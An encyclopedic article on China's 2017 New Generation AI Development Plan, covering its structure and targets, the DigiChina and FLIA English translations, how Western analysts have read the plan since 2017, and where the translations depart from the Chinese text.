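# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan in English: the translations and how they have been read

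## What the plan says and which English versions exist

China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划, often shortened to AIDP) in July 2017. In it, the government set goals for AI research, industry and regulation for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030. The plan drew a great deal of attention abroad, though it was not China's first policy on AI. Most readers outside China read it in English, usually in a translation by four analysts for DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

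### What kind of document it is

The State Council is China's cabinet and highest administrative body. Its plans are not statutes, and China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, an entry in an online catalogue of Chinese laws, classes this one as government policy, valid nationwide. Such plans work by assigning tasks to the bodies below the State Council. *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the State Council's document No. 35 of that year, opens with a notice ordering provincial governments, ministries and the Council's own institutions to carry the plan out.

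Many of them responded with plans of their own. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote one for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) noted that it had more immediate guidance and some concrete metrics. In April 2018 the education ministry followed with a plan for universities. Its opening lines, in CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, list implementing No. 35 as its first purpose, ahead of encouraging universities to pursue cutting-edge science and improving their AI research and training. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which publishes research on AI and translates Chinese documents.) The European Chamber, in *China's AI Ambitions*, cautioned that a top-level plan guarantees nothing, but added that State Council papers tend to mobilise local governments and private companies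 quickly.

The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It also printed the plan in No. 22 of its gazette for that year.

Several earlier policies had touched on AI. The table of national initiatives in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) starts with Made in China 2025, a manufacturing strategy of May 2015, and includes a robot industry plan of April 2016 and a science and technology plan of July 2016. The closest forerunner to the 2017 plan, which looked thirteen years ahead, was a three-year plan of May 2016 for areas such as smart homes, self-driving cars, wearables and robots. The introduction to CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry, and the State Council cited it in 2017 as part of the groundwork.

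In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, explained that the internet, big data, supercomputers and neuroscience had changed AI since 1956. He used "new generation" to mean this changed AI, whose features include deep learning and collaboration between people and machines.

The plan has six parts:

1. the strategic situation
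2. overall requirements, which include the targets
3. focus tasks, much the longest part
4. resource allocation
5. supporting measures, such as laws, standards and training
6. organisation and implementation

Part three has six tasks: an innovation system for AI science, a "smart economy", an "intelligent society", military-civilian integration, infrastructure, and a group of large research projects. Boxes in the text list eight areas of basic theory, from big data to quantum computing, along with eight key technologies and five kinds of shared platform. The pages on an intelligent society cover classrooms, hospitals, care for the elderly, courts, traffic and policing. Social control is an open aim of the plan. In part one, the State Council wrote that AI can promptly detect changes in group psychology and that its role in maintaining social stability is irreplaceable.

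### The three steps

The State Council divided its goals into three steps. The table follows the Chinese text, and every yuan figure in it is a minimum ("more than").

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications level with the world's advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
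| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety or security (the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both) |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; China a main world centre of AI innovation, a phrase that translators render differently | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, norms and policies |

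One trillion yuan was worth about 148 billion dollars at the exchange rate in *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), the Chinese State Council's own English summary of the plan.

These industry targets are imprecise. The plan does not define the "core" AI industry or list the "related" ones, so two analysts could count different companies and both claim to be measuring the target. It also gives no starting figure. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) uses an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, which makes the 2020 target a roughly tenfold increase in three years. The core target then grows more slowly, by a factor of about 2.7 between 2020 and 2025 and 2.5 between 2025 and 2030. The related-industry target rises fivefold in the first of those periods but only doubles in the second, and the plan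 does not explain the difference.

The yuan figures are also not spending commitments, and the plan contains no budget. In part four, the State Council said that public money would guide investment and the market would play the leading role. It would draw on existing government investment funds, encourage leading companies to set up AI development funds, and bring in venture capital and public-private partnerships. The plan's basic principles make the same division, leaving the choice of technical route mainly to companies and making government responsible for planning, regulation, security and ethical rules.

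### Weaknesses, risks and the military

The State Council wrote that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and invention patents in AI, and led in speech and visual recognition. It then listed China's weaknesses. The country lacked major original results and trailed the developed countries by a wide margin in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, major products and systems, materials, components, software and interfaces. Its research institutes and companies had not yet built an ecosystem or supply chain with international influence, the supply of top talent fell far short of demand, and infrastructure, regulation and standards all needed work. Much of the task list addresses these weaknesses. To increase the supply of talent, for example, the plan provides for new AI institutes at pilot universities, more places for master's and doctoral students,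 and recruitment of leading foreign scientists through schemes such as Thousand Talents.

On risk, the drafters called AI a disruptive technology that could change employment, strain law and social ethics, violate privacy and unsettle international relations. Their stated aim was development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Part five turns this into measures:

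- research on civil and criminal liability, with a system for tracing and assigning responsibility
- early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, where applications were furthest along
- a code of conduct for the people who design AI products
- supervision of the whole process, from the design of algorithms to the use of products
- heavier penalties for abuse of data and violations of privacy

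Regulators were also to concentrate on risks to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. These are instructions to write rules, and they contain almost no rules themselves. Under the timetable shown in the table, even a first system of AI laws was eight years away.

Military-civilian integration is one of the plan's six tasks and has its own short section. The State Council wanted regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry, with technology moving in both directions. AI was to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. Strong civilian research teams were to join major defence projects, and the results of defence research were to be put to civilian use. Elsewhere, the plan required shared research platforms to serve both military and civilian users. The section gives no targets or sums of money, but it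 states the policy openly, and national defence also appears in the plan's goals for 2025 and 2030.

### Who was to carry it out

The State Council put an existing body, the leading small group for reform of the science and technology system, in charge of coordinating the work and settling major questions. The Ministry of Science and Technology would run the large research projects and house a new office to move the plan forward. A new advisory committee would study long-range questions and assess major decisions. The plan also required annual and mid-term evaluations and allowed projects to be adjusted as the technology changed.

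Both new bodies existed within months. On 15 November 2017 the ministry held a kick-off meeting, covered in *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* by USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China. The promotion office was to work with fifteen ministries and departments. At the meeting, the ministry named four companies to build open platforms: Baidu for self-driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical images and iFlytek for speech.

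Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, described the bodies involved more fully. Three of the seats in the office belonged to organisations of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. The advisory committee, under the engineer Pan Yunhe, had 27 members, most of them academicians and only five from companies. The science ministry had formal leadership, but Triolo and Goodrich judged other bodies equally influential, above all the National Development and Reform Commission, which had broad discretion to hand out subsidies.

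### The English versions

Two complete English translations appeared in 2017, and both are free to read. DigiChina, which began at the American think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University, published one. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) published the other, *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). China Justice Observer sells a third full text. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force, has reissued DigiChina's translation under the series title *In Their Own Words*.

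| Full English text | Translators | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo, Elsa Kania | 1 August 2017; new title October 2018 | Unofficial, free |
| China Aerospace Studies Institute | The same four | 2021 | Republication by a US military institute |
| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen, Adrian Lo | 2017 | Unofficial, free; includes the State Council's covering notice |
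| China Justice Observer | Its own team | Undated | Unofficial, for sale |

DigiChina's translation first appeared as a PDF titled "Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". In October 2018 Webster changed "Next" to "New" in the title to match DigiChina's other writing on the subject, and left the rest of the translation unchanged. One sub-heading still has "next-generation". The China Aerospace Studies Institute used "New Generation" in its heading but reproduced New America's original introduction, which uses "Next Generation", directly below. Both names refer to the same plan and, in these cases, the same translation.

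No full official English text seems to exist. The Chinese government and state media published only short English accounts in July 2017. The State Council's summary, dated 20 July, is about a page long. It includes the 2030 goal and the trillion-yuan figure and openly mentions military uses, but it omits the targets for 2020 and 2025 and the list of weaknesses. Zhang's China Daily article of the same day, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017), gave the 150 billion yuan target for 2020. A day later, the state broadcaster's report, CGTN's *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017), covered all three stages, and Xinhua's piece with Wang followed on 22 July. The *China Science and Technology Newsletter* also has an English article, which We Count's catalogue entry, *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, lists under the "Next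 Generation" name. None of these replaces the full document, so anyone who wants the government's exact words has to read the Chinese.

Nobody appears to have counted how often writers cite each version, but the DigiChina text is used well outside China studies. By spring 2018, a copy of the original New America PDF was on a computer science course page at Florida State University. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a paper by engineers, cites the Stanford page. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of policy around the world, relies on FLIA's version for the Chinese plan.

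DigiChina's lead probably comes from what surrounded its translation, since FLIA's text is also complete and free. DigiChina's version appeared twelve days after the plan, alongside *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis by the same four people, so a journalist or official could get the text and a reading of it in one visit. The translation's introduction presented the translators as specialists in Chinese technology policy, with posts at Leiden, Yale and the consultancy Eurasia Group, whereas FLIA credited a scholar, a research assistant and an intern. DigiChina then kept translating related documents and referring readers back to this one, as Triolo and Goodrich did in their essay. The Air Force institute's reissue also brought it to people who study China's military.

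## How Western analysts have read the plan since 2017

DigiChina published a three-part analysis beside its translation, in which the four translators did not all read the plan the same way. Elsa Kania saw a strategy that might help China overtake the United States. Rogier Creemers saw a product of China's planning bureaucracy that offered something to everyone. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster highlighted the passages on law and ethics. Much of the later commentary in English develops one of these views, and Kania's was echoed most clearly in Washington.

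### A bid to overtake the United States

In *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, Mcdonald (2017) reported for the Associated Press that Beijing wanted to become a global leader in AI in little more than a decade. He cautioned that the announcement gave no details of funding or legal changes, and that China's earlier technology plans had had mixed results. In 2009, for example, Beijing set a target of five million electric cars sold a year by 2020, but sales in 2016 were just over 300,000.

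Kania thought the plan was more than rhetoric because it was specific. In her part of the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, she described "an extensive and detailed agenda, with sustained focus and significant funding". She pointed to the recruitment of scientists, the purchase of foreign companies, and research that might change the field, such as brain-inspired AI and machine learning on quantum computers. She also expected the military to draw on civilian advances, though she warned that transferring them to military use would not be simple. She thought China might therefore lead the AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process".

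This argument is weakest on funding, because the plan contains no budget. Later evidence partly supports her. Gregory Allen, writing for the Center for a New American Security in Washington in 2019, put national and local spending on AI clearly in the tens of billions of dollars. The government did not publish a total, but at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave the best-known version of this reading in November 2017. In the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (CNAS, 2017), he said he had read the Chinese strategy and it was "pretty simple". He said China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He told the audience that the Chinese government had said this itself.

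That was a loose paraphrase. The 2020 target does amount to catching up, but the 2025 target covers only some technologies and applications, and neither the United States nor dominance is mentioned in any of the targets.

Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Schmidt's paraphrase of the plan as his own forecast. His actual forecast, given in answer to a question, was milder. He assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that the two countries might then be level, and he found it "hard to see how China would have passed us" by that time. He used the plan to argue for an American strategy, with more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, and compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. A CNAS commentary (2017) supported him a month later and disputed the cliché that Chinese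 companies only copy, citing a Baidu speech recognition system that outperformed people a year before any Western firm's did.

Schmidt later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the White House in 2021. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) quoted the commission's finding that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead within a decade if trends continued. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and recommended $40 billion for federal research and development as a "modest down payment". The letter does not name the 2017 plan, but a decade from 2021 ends close to the plan's final date of 2030.

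Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) dates American fear of losing an AI race to the plan's release and describes how companies then used that fear. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Scale AI and Palantir cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. The companies' gains from the race story do not show that it was false, and the article acknowledges that some of the people who told it believed it.

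*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese military articles published between 1988 and 2022 and written mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The writers admired American AI, worried about a widening gap, and focused on catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it. The study also treats the 2017 plan as a quick imitation of two White House reports from 2016. However, published articles cannot reveal secret plans, and China may later want to lead even if it first wants to catch up.

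### A signal for officials and companies

Creemers compared Chinese policymaking to a pyramid of champagne glasses. The leadership decides the main problem of the age, which fills the top glass, and smaller problems cascade to the layers below. In 2017, the main problem was the gap between what the Chinese people needed and what the economy could produce, and AI was one more tool for closing it.

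He wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because the Moon landing had a single clear goal and the plan was "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives". He thought some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy, but he still expected the government to put considerable resources into the plan. He also thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because officials were also worried about health costs in an ageing country and traffic in its largest cities.

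Triolo and Webster also saw a bureaucratic motive. They believed the declining Ministry of Science and Technology had driven the plan, which helped keep the ministry relevant by linking AI to virtually every other notable science programme.

Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), accepted Creemers's comparison of the plan to a list for Santa but thought Creemers had underrated how well such a list could work. Sheehan counted 530 words of strategic objectives in the English text and 6,704 words of tasks. Foreign readers had concentrated on the objectives, which were too abstract to guide a mayor. The tasks gave local officials hundreds of things to try, from smart fisheries to parcel sorting.

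In his account, the State Council's endorsement of AI gave officials seeking promotion a way to stand out. They could deliver something listed in the plan, using subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects. A police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI fund. Such projects created customers and data for private companies, which did most of the innovation. By contrast, central officials designed China's high-speed rail network and state companies built it.

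Sheehan allowed for exceptions, including chips and military work, where Beijing gave more direct orders. He also expected tens of billions of dollars in waste. He thought the approach was better suited to building an industry than to producing scientific breakthroughs, since deep learning had come from a few researchers in a neglected area of the field. Part of his argument depends on inferring how the party decides which officials to promote, because it does not publish its criteria.

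DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* similarly argues that State Council plans generally set a direction without concrete steps. Its example of a local response is Beijing's Zhiyuan Plan to fund AI researchers. In an essay for the British foundation Nesta, Ding also stressed the role of provinces and cities but warned against overstating the scale and success of their efforts.

Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, had already set out the wider case. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, listed four myths and answered each:

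| Myth | Ding's answer |
|---|---|
| China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan | Local governments and companies were already planning, and much of the plan came from earlier science policies |
| China's approach is top-down and monolithic | Agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursue their own interests |
| China is winning the AI arms race | China may define winning differently, and its capabilities were about half of America's |
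| China hardly discusses AI ethics and safety | Substantive discussion was emerging, without a consensus |

The "half" comes from an index that Ding built to estimate each country's share of the world's AI capabilities. He used proxy measures for four areas: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data. The totals would match only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the other three areas. Ding called the index a first estimate and cared more about the relative sizes than the exact scores.

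Triolo and Goodrich had complained a month earlier of "unfounded reports" that China had already surpassed the United States. They argued that the government was building on a surge of private investment, and asked whether the plan would fade as national pushes for the internet of things and big data had done. Yet their table of Chinese policies describes the plan in wording like Schmidt's, as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030".

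Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) is the most thorough critique of the top-down view. Zeng called China's AI strategy a loose slogan, kept vague so that many domestic interests could use it. He reported that 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and that all 14 issued more after July 2017. Many of the new plans continued or modified the old ones, even though they looked like obedience to Beijing, and some provinces relabelled existing work to win central support.

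Zeng's dates do not fully prove that the process was bottom-up. Made in China 2025 appeared in May 2015 and the central government's three-year AI plan in May 2016, so some of those provinces may have been responding to earlier signals from Beijing. His example from Guangdong is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", announced in February 2016. But he also traces the earliest provincial AI plans back to 2009. He quotes Xi Jinping calling AI a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition, and concedes that this shows a great-power mindset. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that geopolitics was "largely irrelevant", which fits local officials much better than it fits Xi.

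### A programme for development and regulation

Triolo and Webster thought the State Council's attention to law, regulation and ethics was "an uncommonly foresighted approach". They expected the resulting rules to reflect China's political system, and urged the United States and the European Union to develop rules based on their own values. They also read the plan as a programme for better public services in areas such as transport, pensions and policing. This promise was familiar, since Chinese bookshops had begun to fill their governance shelves with books about e-government a decade earlier.

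*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists the plan first in a table of notable documents on AI governance. The study generally leaves out policies that mainly promote industry, but it includes the plan because it set a timetable for regulation. China later finished binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on synthetic images, video and text in 2022, and released a draft on generative AI in April 2023.

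The content of these rules has other origins. Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to the party's 2017 backlash against ByteDance, whose apps used algorithms to choose the news people saw. Public anger over the treatment of delivery workers later led officials to add protections for them. The first party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes dates from December 2020.

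The science ministry led the plan's implementation, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, wrote the most important rules. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes the years before 2020 as a period of "minimal regulation" in which the agency had only a marginal role in AI policy. Triolo and Webster were right that the drafters had thought about rules early, but it is much harder to show that the plan shaped their content.

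### From educated guesses to DeepSeek

By 2019 the translators' project, DigiChina, had become less enthusiastic about the targets. The introduction to its October essay collection, *AI Policy and China*, referred back to the three original views and praised the "remarkable efforts" of Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers, but added that the plan's drafters might admit their targets were "educated guesses". In the same collection, Jordan Schneider asked whether China faced an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding. In contrast to the hopeful view of 2017, Karman Lucero argued that government plans and political tightening together formed a barrier to AI governance, according to DigiChina's summary.

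The guesses were about a technology that soon changed. In 2017, as the Carnegie Endowment paper explains, Chinese leaders thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. Chinese companies did very well in some of these, and by the early 2020s many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas, or even passed it.

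The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 undermined that belief, a month after new American controls on chip exports had worsened China's outlook. China's success in image and speech recognition had not given it a lead in large language models. The government became more lenient as a result. Its April 2023 draft rules on generative AI had required all training data and output to be accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After scholars and companies objected, regulators softened the final version in July.

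Western opinion turned again in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Carnegie paper placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in American Affairs, judged DeepSeek's technical advances overstated, but argued that the shock in the United States showed too many Americans had assumed Chinese companies could not make breakthroughs of their own. CNAS had attacked the same cliché in 2017.

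### AI Plus, the new five-year plan and AGI

In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, a policy for spreading AI through the economy and society. Its best-known targets are 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* reads these as adoption rates for AI-powered devices and agents, while the American Affairs essay applies them to integrating AI into six key areas. ChinaTalk points out that there is no objective way to measure success, a problem the 2017 industry targets share.

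AI Plus fits the domestic reading better than the 2017 plan, which made military-civilian integration one of its six tasks. AI Plus does not mention defence, and it mentions national security only once, in a passage on domestic governance. ChinaTalk warned against concluding that the army had no plans for AI, since the document contains only what the government chose to say in public.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2026, uses more competitive language. It mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan, and aims to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". It also says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

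The newest form of the race argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries and services, and that AGI was not their goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* draws the same contrast between China's aims and Silicon Valley's.

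Transformer's article, which draws on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds evidence from China's actions. AI Plus does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The article also cites a funding gap between the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had raised about $2 billion including its public offering, and OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

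Part of the opposing case is about the future. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. Both warnings could be right even if China is not racing today, so AI Plus does not refute them.

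The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have both said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. The American Affairs essay cites new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously, and concludes that Beijing has not yet settled on one approach. That conclusion fits the five-year plan's wording better than the view that Beijing is racing or the view that it is uninterested. But a government that is still exploring could change course quickly, and the public documents might not show the change until later.

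### What the plan committed China to, and what it caused

Western analysts disagree about what the plan commits China to. Ding rejected the idea that China was winning an arms race, but he thought the plan clearly stated an ambition to lead the world. Whether that means beating the United States depends partly on wording. Several countries can be at a "world-leading level", but only one can be the "primary" centre of AI innovation. Translators have also used "major", which allows for more than one. The plan's domestic orders to ministries and provinces are firmer commitments, although the task list was so long that local officials could largely choose what to work on.

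Analysts also disagree about whether the plan caused what followed. The Carnegie Endowment paper calls it a "catalyzing force" that mobilised ministries, local governments and companies. Some of the paper's figures suggest a smaller role. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, but the plan came out only in July of that year. The state's venture capital system dated from 2005, and the plan redirected it towards AI. Ding noted that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared.

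Triolo and Webster had anticipated this difficulty. They expected private companies to bring China close to the front in several uses of AI by 2030, and suspected that the government's plan might not be the deciding factor. The plan's influence is easiest to see in the offices and committees it created, and probably in the timing of some local subsidies. It is hard to see in DeepSeek's R1, which did much to revive Western fears of a Chinese lead. The Carnegie paper observes that China's own leaders seemed surprised by their developers' success.

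## How the English versions differ from the Chinese text

Both complete translations, by DigiChina and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA), get the plan's structure, dates and most of its content right. Both also contain mistakes, some in passages that analysts often quote. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of either. DigiChina's translators invited corrections in 2017, but the mistakes below are still in the text on its site.

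### The goal for 2030

The disputed words are 总体达到世界领先水平，成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. Their grammatical subject is AI theory, technology and applications. The clause does not name China, so English translators have to add the name.

| Chinese | Literal sense | DigiChina | FLIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 总体 | overall, on the whole | omitted | omitted |
| 达到世界领先水平 | reach a world-leading level | "should achieve world-leading levels" | "achieve the world's leading level" |
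| 成为 | become | "making China" | "to be" |
| 世界主要 | the world's main, or major | "the world's primary" | "the major … of the world" |
| 人工智能创新中心 | AI innovation centre | "AI innovation center" | "artificial intelligence innovation center" |

Omitting 总体 ("overall") makes the 2030 goal sound more demanding than it is. With the word included, China could trail in some areas and still meet the goal. The word also marks the step up from the 2025 goal, in which only some technologies are to lead. Both teams kept "overall" in the 2020 goal but left it out of the 2030 goal. China Justice Observer's short summary translates it as "generally", in the phrase "will generally be world-leading".

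主要 (*zhuyao*) is harder to translate. It can mean "main", which usually implies only one, or "major", which allows for several. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase does not show whether the English should use "a" or "the".

DigiChina's own text supports "a major", since it translates 世界主要发达国家 as "the world's major developed countries". The Chinese government's English accounts also support it. In July 2017 Xinhua wrote "a major center for AI innovation", the State Council's summary had "a global innovation center", and China Daily (2017) had "an AI innovation center". Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told Xinhua that the plan was not aimed at challenging the international status of certain countries. He also invited Google and Amazon to open research centres in China, according to China Daily. Li's denial is weak evidence about the wording, because an official presenting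 the plan abroad had reason to be reassuring whatever the text meant. Two other phrases in the 2030 goals are better evidence. The State Council wanted "important influence" in international AI research and a place in the front ranks of innovative countries, and the front ranks can include more than one country.

One argument for "primary" is that the words just before it describe China leading the world overall, which would naturally make it the main centre. The same goals also call for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology. In the 2025 goals, AI is to become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which both teams translated as "the main driving force". That phrase is a closer parallel to the disputed one than "major developed countries", because it also describes a single thing.

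The word 领先 (leading) in "world-leading", however, seems to describe a level that several competitors can reach. The State Council already called China's speech and visual recognition world-leading in 2017, and it wanted several "globally leading" AI companies by 2020.

Xi Jinping used almost the same phrase in May 2018, when he said China should become a 世界主要科学中心, a main or major world centre of science. The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech in 2021, and translators divided in the same way:

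- DigiChina's version, Xi (2021), in *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, has "primary" in the title and "main" in the body. All four translators of the AI plan worked on it.
- MERICS's *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is staying the course*, from a German research institute, has "the world's main scientific center".
- Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has "one of the world's major science centers".
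- The official English text, Xi (2021), in *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation*, has "a major world center".

Chinese officials probably did not soften the phrase to play down China's ambitions for foreign readers, because other parts of the official English version of this speech are tougher than DigiChina's translation. In the official version, Xi promises to "catch up with and eventually surpass advanced countries", while in DigiChina's, China moves from following, to running alongside, to leading.

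The word 主要 leaves unclear whether the plan wants China to be one of the world's main AI innovation centres or the foremost one. Adding 之一 ("one of") would have made the first reading explicit, and using 首要 or 第一 would have made the second explicit. "Primary" is a defensible translation, but it commits China to more than the Chinese text does. "A major" leaves the number of centres open but sounds a little weak, since many places are major centres of something. "A main AI innovation centre of the world", with 主要 beside it, is clumsy but closer to the Chinese than either.

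English-language writers quote the plan's goal in different words. In the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, the introduction quotes "the world's primary AI innovation center", while Kania's part quotes "premier innovation center". CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (February 2018) has "the world's premier AI innovation center". *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* cites FLIA's text but describes the aim as becoming "the world leader in AI innovation", which is stronger than FLIA's wording. The state news agency Xinhua uses both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center" in *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024).

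FLIA made a plainer mistake in the industry goal for 2030, where it translated 国际领先水平, an internationally leading level of competitiveness, as "international advanced level". The plan uses "advanced" (先进) for 2020 and "leading" (领先) for 2030, so FLIA's wording understates the 2030 goal. DigiChina got that line right but made the same mistake in part four, where it translated "internationally leading" innovation bases as "internationally advanced" ones.

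### Law, ethics and risk

The passages on risk suffered more than the targets did, especially in DigiChina's version.

| Literal sense of the Chinese | DigiChina | FLIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI may strain law and social ethics (社会伦理) | "impact on legal and social theories" | "impact law and social ethics" |
| meet risks and challenges with foresight (前瞻应对风险挑战) | omitted | "foresee the risks and challenges" |
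| take part in global AI research and governance (治理) | "management" | "management" |
| clarify the legal subject in AI (法律主体) | "clarify the main body of AI" | "Clarify the legalities of AI" |
| a code of conduct for the people who design AI products | "ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products" | "code of ethics for R&D designers of AI products" |
| help people who lose their jobs to AI into new ones | "smooth transfer of simple and repetitive workers due to AI" | "smooth transition of workers due to AI" |

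DigiChina's "social theories" is probably a misreading of "social ethics". The words for ethics (伦理) and theory (理论) share the character 理, and 伦 and 论 look alike. Wang Zhigang's remarks in Xinhua confirm the intended meaning, since he listed "disrupting social ethics" among the dangers. DigiChina's translation leaves out ethics in two other places. In the plan's last sentence, it has "social, theoretical, and legal challenges" instead of social, ethical, and legal ones, and in a research task on the law and ethics of AI, it mentions only "legal principles".

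DigiChina's full translation still contains plenty about ethics, in the targets and throughout part five, but quotations from it can mislead. For example, a writer who copies its list of dangers from part one will leave out ethics.

The omission from the guiding ideology paragraph is more serious, because that paragraph sets the political line for everything after it and the missing clause is its only mention of risk. DigiChina also reversed the meaning of the next clause. In the Chinese, the spread of AI is to be centred on humanity's sustainable development, whereas DigiChina's translation makes "intelligentization" the centre of that development. FLIA's "sustainable development as the center of the intelligent" is poor English but keeps the original relationship between the two.

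By contrast, translating 治理 as "management" does little harm. It slightly obscures China's wish to help write international rules, but both teams used "global governance" in part five, where the State Council returned to the subject.

A legal subject is a person or body that can hold rights and duties. In AI, deciding who or what counts as a legal subject could mean deciding which company is responsible for an accident, or whether a machine could have legal standing of its own. Neither translation shows that the State Council raised this question.

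Part five also lists problems for countries to study together, including one that both teams translated as "robot alienation" (机器人异化). In Chinese, 异化 is the word for Marx's "alienation", in which something people have made becomes a power over them. Applied to robots, it probably means machines escaping or turning against human control. If so, this is the closest the plan comes to what English speakers now call loss of control, but readers of the literal translation might think it refers to people feeling estranged by robots.

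### Safety or security

English-speaking engineers generally use "safety" for freedom from accidental harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, and is also part of the terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", so a translator has to choose between the two English words each time it appears.

DigiChina translated 安全 sometimes as "safe" or "safety" and sometimes as "secure" or "security". In part one, AI development should be "safe, reliable, and controllable", while in part two, applications should be "secure and controllable". In part five, 安全监管 is "safety supervision" in the passage on robots but "security supervision" in a heading three subsections later. FLIA used "safety" in all four places, though it used "security" elsewhere, for example in a principle for technical standards. Both teams wrote that AI could give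 warning about "social security" operations, which could be mistaken for pensions, but the Chinese refers to the safe running of society.

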